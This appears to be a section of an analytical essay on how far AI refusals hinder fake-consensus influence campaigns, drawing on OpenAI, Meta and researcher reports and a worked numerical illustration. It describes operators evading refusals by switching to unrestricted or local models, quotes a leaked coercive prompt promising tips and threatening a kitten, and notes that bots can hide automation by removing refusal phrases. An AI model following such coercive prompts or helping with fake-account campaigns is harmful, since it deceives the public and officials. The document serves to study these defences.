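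The user proposed six tactics. Operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger over American tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. They would also use fake accounts to complain about the cost of living. Finally, they would pose as foreign residents and email Japanese politicians to object to her views on immigration, a form of simulated social proof aimed at officials.

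The model refused, but at the end of October the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered every line of attack except Inner Mongolia, claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support, and named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found the hashtag on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. The posts didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. In another report, the user said that teams in the same province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

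The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since the user already had a plan. The campaign found almost no audience, but the refusal probably contributed little to that. By late November none of its YouTube videos had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, and the unit's other work did badly too. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments.

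The refusal may have left the operators' work less polished. Their first hashtag was in awkward Japanese, and a more natural version appeared only in November. A good assistant could have corrected it in seconds, but the correction wouldn't have gained the accounts any followers.

ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign but still edited the user's status reports, and OpenAI learned from those reports that the campaign had gone ahead.

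### Operators who switched models

Other operators have moved to models with fewer restrictions. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) traced at least 686 fake X accounts that posed as American conservatives and replied to real users' posts. The accounts seem to have been meant to make candidates look more or less popular than they were. In May 2024, one account posted that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. In June, the network switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to have fewer restrictions.

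Linvill and Warren could tell that the network had switched to Dolphin because the model's instructions leaked into some posts. The instructions included a promise of a $2,000 tip for the model and its mother each time it obeyed, and a warning that a kitten would die each time it refused. The network posted much more from mid-June, but a presidential debate was also approaching, so the new model may not have been the reason. It is also unknown whether refusals prompted the switch.

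Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a better-funded case. CopyCop, another name for the Russian campaign Storm-1516, set up more than 300 fake websites in 2025. It probably filled many of them using uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped fund. Some published articles still contained the model's replies to its operators, including one giving its knowledge cutoff date. Recorded Future thinks the local models make such mistakes more likely, because removing a model's restrictions can also make it follow instructions less well. Even so, the network's stories regularly drew high engagement.

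In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used Chinese open-source models to build agents that ran thousands of fake accounts (summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, 2026). The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false political information. American officials called this one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

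One of the companies, IntelEye in Tel Aviv, used DeepSeek to run roughly 1,000 accounts before an Israeli election. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Co-founder Maor Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research. He also said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts the company bought had worked, and that their comments weren't very good at boosting engagement. If that is right, IntelEye had more trouble with its accounts than with its model.

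These cases leave little doubt that organised operators can switch to other tools after a refusal. We can't use them to estimate what share do, because the cases don't include operators who gave up when refused.

### How well small models keep up a persona

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested four models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Each played eight political personas, such as a sarcastic far-right man or an empathetic moderate, in 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView. The models replied once to the original post and once to a comment that had changed the poster's mind.

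A judge model scored how well each reply matched the persona's style, tone and politics. Median scores ranged only from 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 across the models. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The far-left and far-right personas also became more extreme when they had an argument to answer. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 percent of their replies to the original post counted as extreme, compared with 69 to 85 percent of their replies to the comment.

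The judge was one of the four models, and no person checked its scores. The replies were also independent of one another, and the personas had no jobs or families to keep consistent. The experiment therefore suggests that a small model can fill a comment section with consistent voices, but it doesn't show that the model would still name the same hospital as the invented nurse's workplace three weeks later. An operator could easily store her biography and add it to every request.

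### What refusal can still do

Refusal might stop casual users. A café owner who asks for ten fake reviews on a whim may drop the idea when the assistant declines, or accept its offer to write to real customers instead. This is probably the most important reply to the objection that users can turn to other tools, but it lacks direct evidence, because an AI company can see that a user has left but not what he did next.

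There is some evidence that refusal adds cost and delay. CopyCop's operators had to run their own servers and published embarrassing errors. These are small problems for a state agency. How much refusal hinders the café owner depends on other companies, since some models comply with about nine in ten requests to promote false claims and the owner may easily be able to switch to another free chatbot.

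Refusal also keeps the most capable agents out of deceptive campaigns, though the evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic's simulated influence operations suggest that its models could run much of a campaign if they didn't refuse. This benefit lasts only until open-weight models are as capable, and the agents in The New York Times's investigation could already open accounts and coordinate messages.

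Bot accounts sometimes post a model's refusal by mistake, which leaves public evidence that they are automated. These posts were the most common giveaway in the botnet that Yang and Menczer studied, according to The Conversation's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) reports a few more from fake Trump supporters. A careful operator can avoid posting refusals by searching each draft for phrases like "I cannot comply".

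Inside the AI company, though, most of the evidence comes from keeping records, not from refusing. If ChatGPT had helped with the Takaichi plan, OpenAI would have had the same conversation on file, plus text that investigators could search for online. A refusal might also drive a user away before investigators learn more. This weakens the claim that refusal helps investigators, though it doesn't justify helping with the deception.

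The last reply is moral. An AI company can reasonably decline to have its model write the nurse's messages even if another model will, just as a locksmith can refuse to open a stranger's door for a man with a grudge even if other locksmiths would do it. This argument doesn't depend on whether users would switch to another tool. But it doesn't show that refusal protects any neighbours, so it can't justify turning away large numbers of honest users on weak suspicion.

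### An illustration with 100 requests

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to help them fake agreement. Sixty are casual users, and 20 percent of them would switch to another tool after a refusal. Forty are organised operators, and 90 percent of them would switch. The assistant refuses 95 percent of each group, and everyone who switches gets what they wanted. (All of these numbers are invented.)

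The assistant refuses 57 casual users and 38 organised operators. About 46 of the casual users give up, but only about 4 of the organised operators do, so refusal prevents about half of all the attempts.

The result looks quite different if an organised attempt does much more harm than a casual one:

| Harm of one organised attempt, compared with a casual one | Total harm prevented (percent) | Part of the prevented harm that comes from organised attempts (percent) |
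|---|---|---|
| The same | 49 | 8 |
| 12 times as much | 17 | 50 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 89 |

The objection is mostly right in the last row, because 90 percent of the harm still happens. Yet the four operators who gave up now matter far more than the 46 casual users. Even refusing every request would stop only 0.2 more organised attempts on average, because most operators would still go elsewhere.

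The quality of the substitute makes a bigger difference. Suppose anyone who switches does 20 percent less harm, because the other model makes more mistakes or takes longer to set up. Among the 34 organised operators who switch, this prevents as much harm as stopping nearly seven of them, more than the four who gave up. In the last row, the total harm prevented rises from 10 to 27 percent. Researchers studying what refusal achieves should therefore measure how much worse the alternatives are as well as how many people use them.

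Other companies' choices matter mainly for casual users, because organised operators could still download a model if every popular assistant refused. In that case, perhaps only 5 percent of casual users would find another tool, and refusal would prevent about 54 casual attempts instead of 46.

The developer doesn't fit either group well. He is an amateur, but he has a lot of money at stake and needs only four short messages. If a model refused, he would most likely write them himself. A refusal would matter more if he wanted the four residents to answer questions for weeks, since that is much more work to do by hand.

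### Bans, platforms, identity checks and labels

An account ban can stop an operator from using a model for anything, including translation and editing requests that look innocent individually. The AI company can also share what it has found. OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Meta (2026) says that information from OpenAI led it to a network of 24 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages, some of which belonged to invented analysts with AI-generated faces and videos. But bans tend to come after operators have already used the models, as with the two China-linked groups that OpenAI reported in June 2026. A banned operator can also open a new account or download a model.

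Social media platforms can remove fake accounts whichever model wrote the posts. Meta found some use of generative AI in every network covered by its August 2026 report, but identified the networks through their behaviour, technical signs and links between accounts. In one network, run from Israel, clusters of automated accounts used an AI company's service to post relevant comments on the network's main accounts, to make those accounts look popular and reach more people. An assistant asked for one such comment would have little reason to refuse, but Meta could see clusters of accounts boosting the same few accounts.

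Meta concludes that its methods still work against AI-enabled operations, but it is judging its own performance and can't count the networks it missed. Platforms also vary widely in how quickly they act. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Linvill found at least 59 of the accounts in question had no engagement, probably because X had suspended them early. But Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that an Iranian network posing as Americans had about 79,400 Instagram followers by the time Meta removed it, and that Meta described its reach as "moderate". Operators also come back. The Russian campaign Doppelganger disappeared from Meta's platforms for more than a month in early 2026, then returned with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary.

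Identity checks make each fake account more expensive. If a check costs £10, 10,000 accounts cost an extra £100,000, but the developer's four accounts cost only £40 more. A residents' group can do better by asking newcomers for a house number or for a neighbour who will vouch for them. Strict checks would also shut out people with good reasons to be anonymous, and they can't stop real people from lending their names to a campaign.

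Labels let readers judge a text for themselves, while refusal means honest users don't get the text. An operator can delete a label on the text, but a label the platform attaches to the account is harder to avoid. For example, OpenAI's February report describes a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower", which belonged to a pro-Russian operation. Facebook's information panel showed the page had previously been called "Farmtown5".

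For the four invented residents, the measures differ mainly in when they act and whether switching models defeats them:

| Measure | Can it act before the first message? | Does it work if the developer uses an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No |
| Ban by the AI company | Only if earlier requests looked suspicious | No |
| Removal by the chat platform | Rarely | Yes |
| Identity check on joining | Yes | Yes |
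| Label on AI-written text | No, it arrives with the message | Only if he leaves it on |

Refusal helps most where the other measures are weak. In the earlier illustration, suppose the organised operators all post on large public platforms, which catch 80 percent of what they post. Then 8 of their 40 attempts would succeed without refusal, and about 7 with it. Suppose also that the casual users all post in small private chats, where platforms catch only 10 percent. Then 54 of their 60 attempts would succeed without refusal, and about 13 with it.
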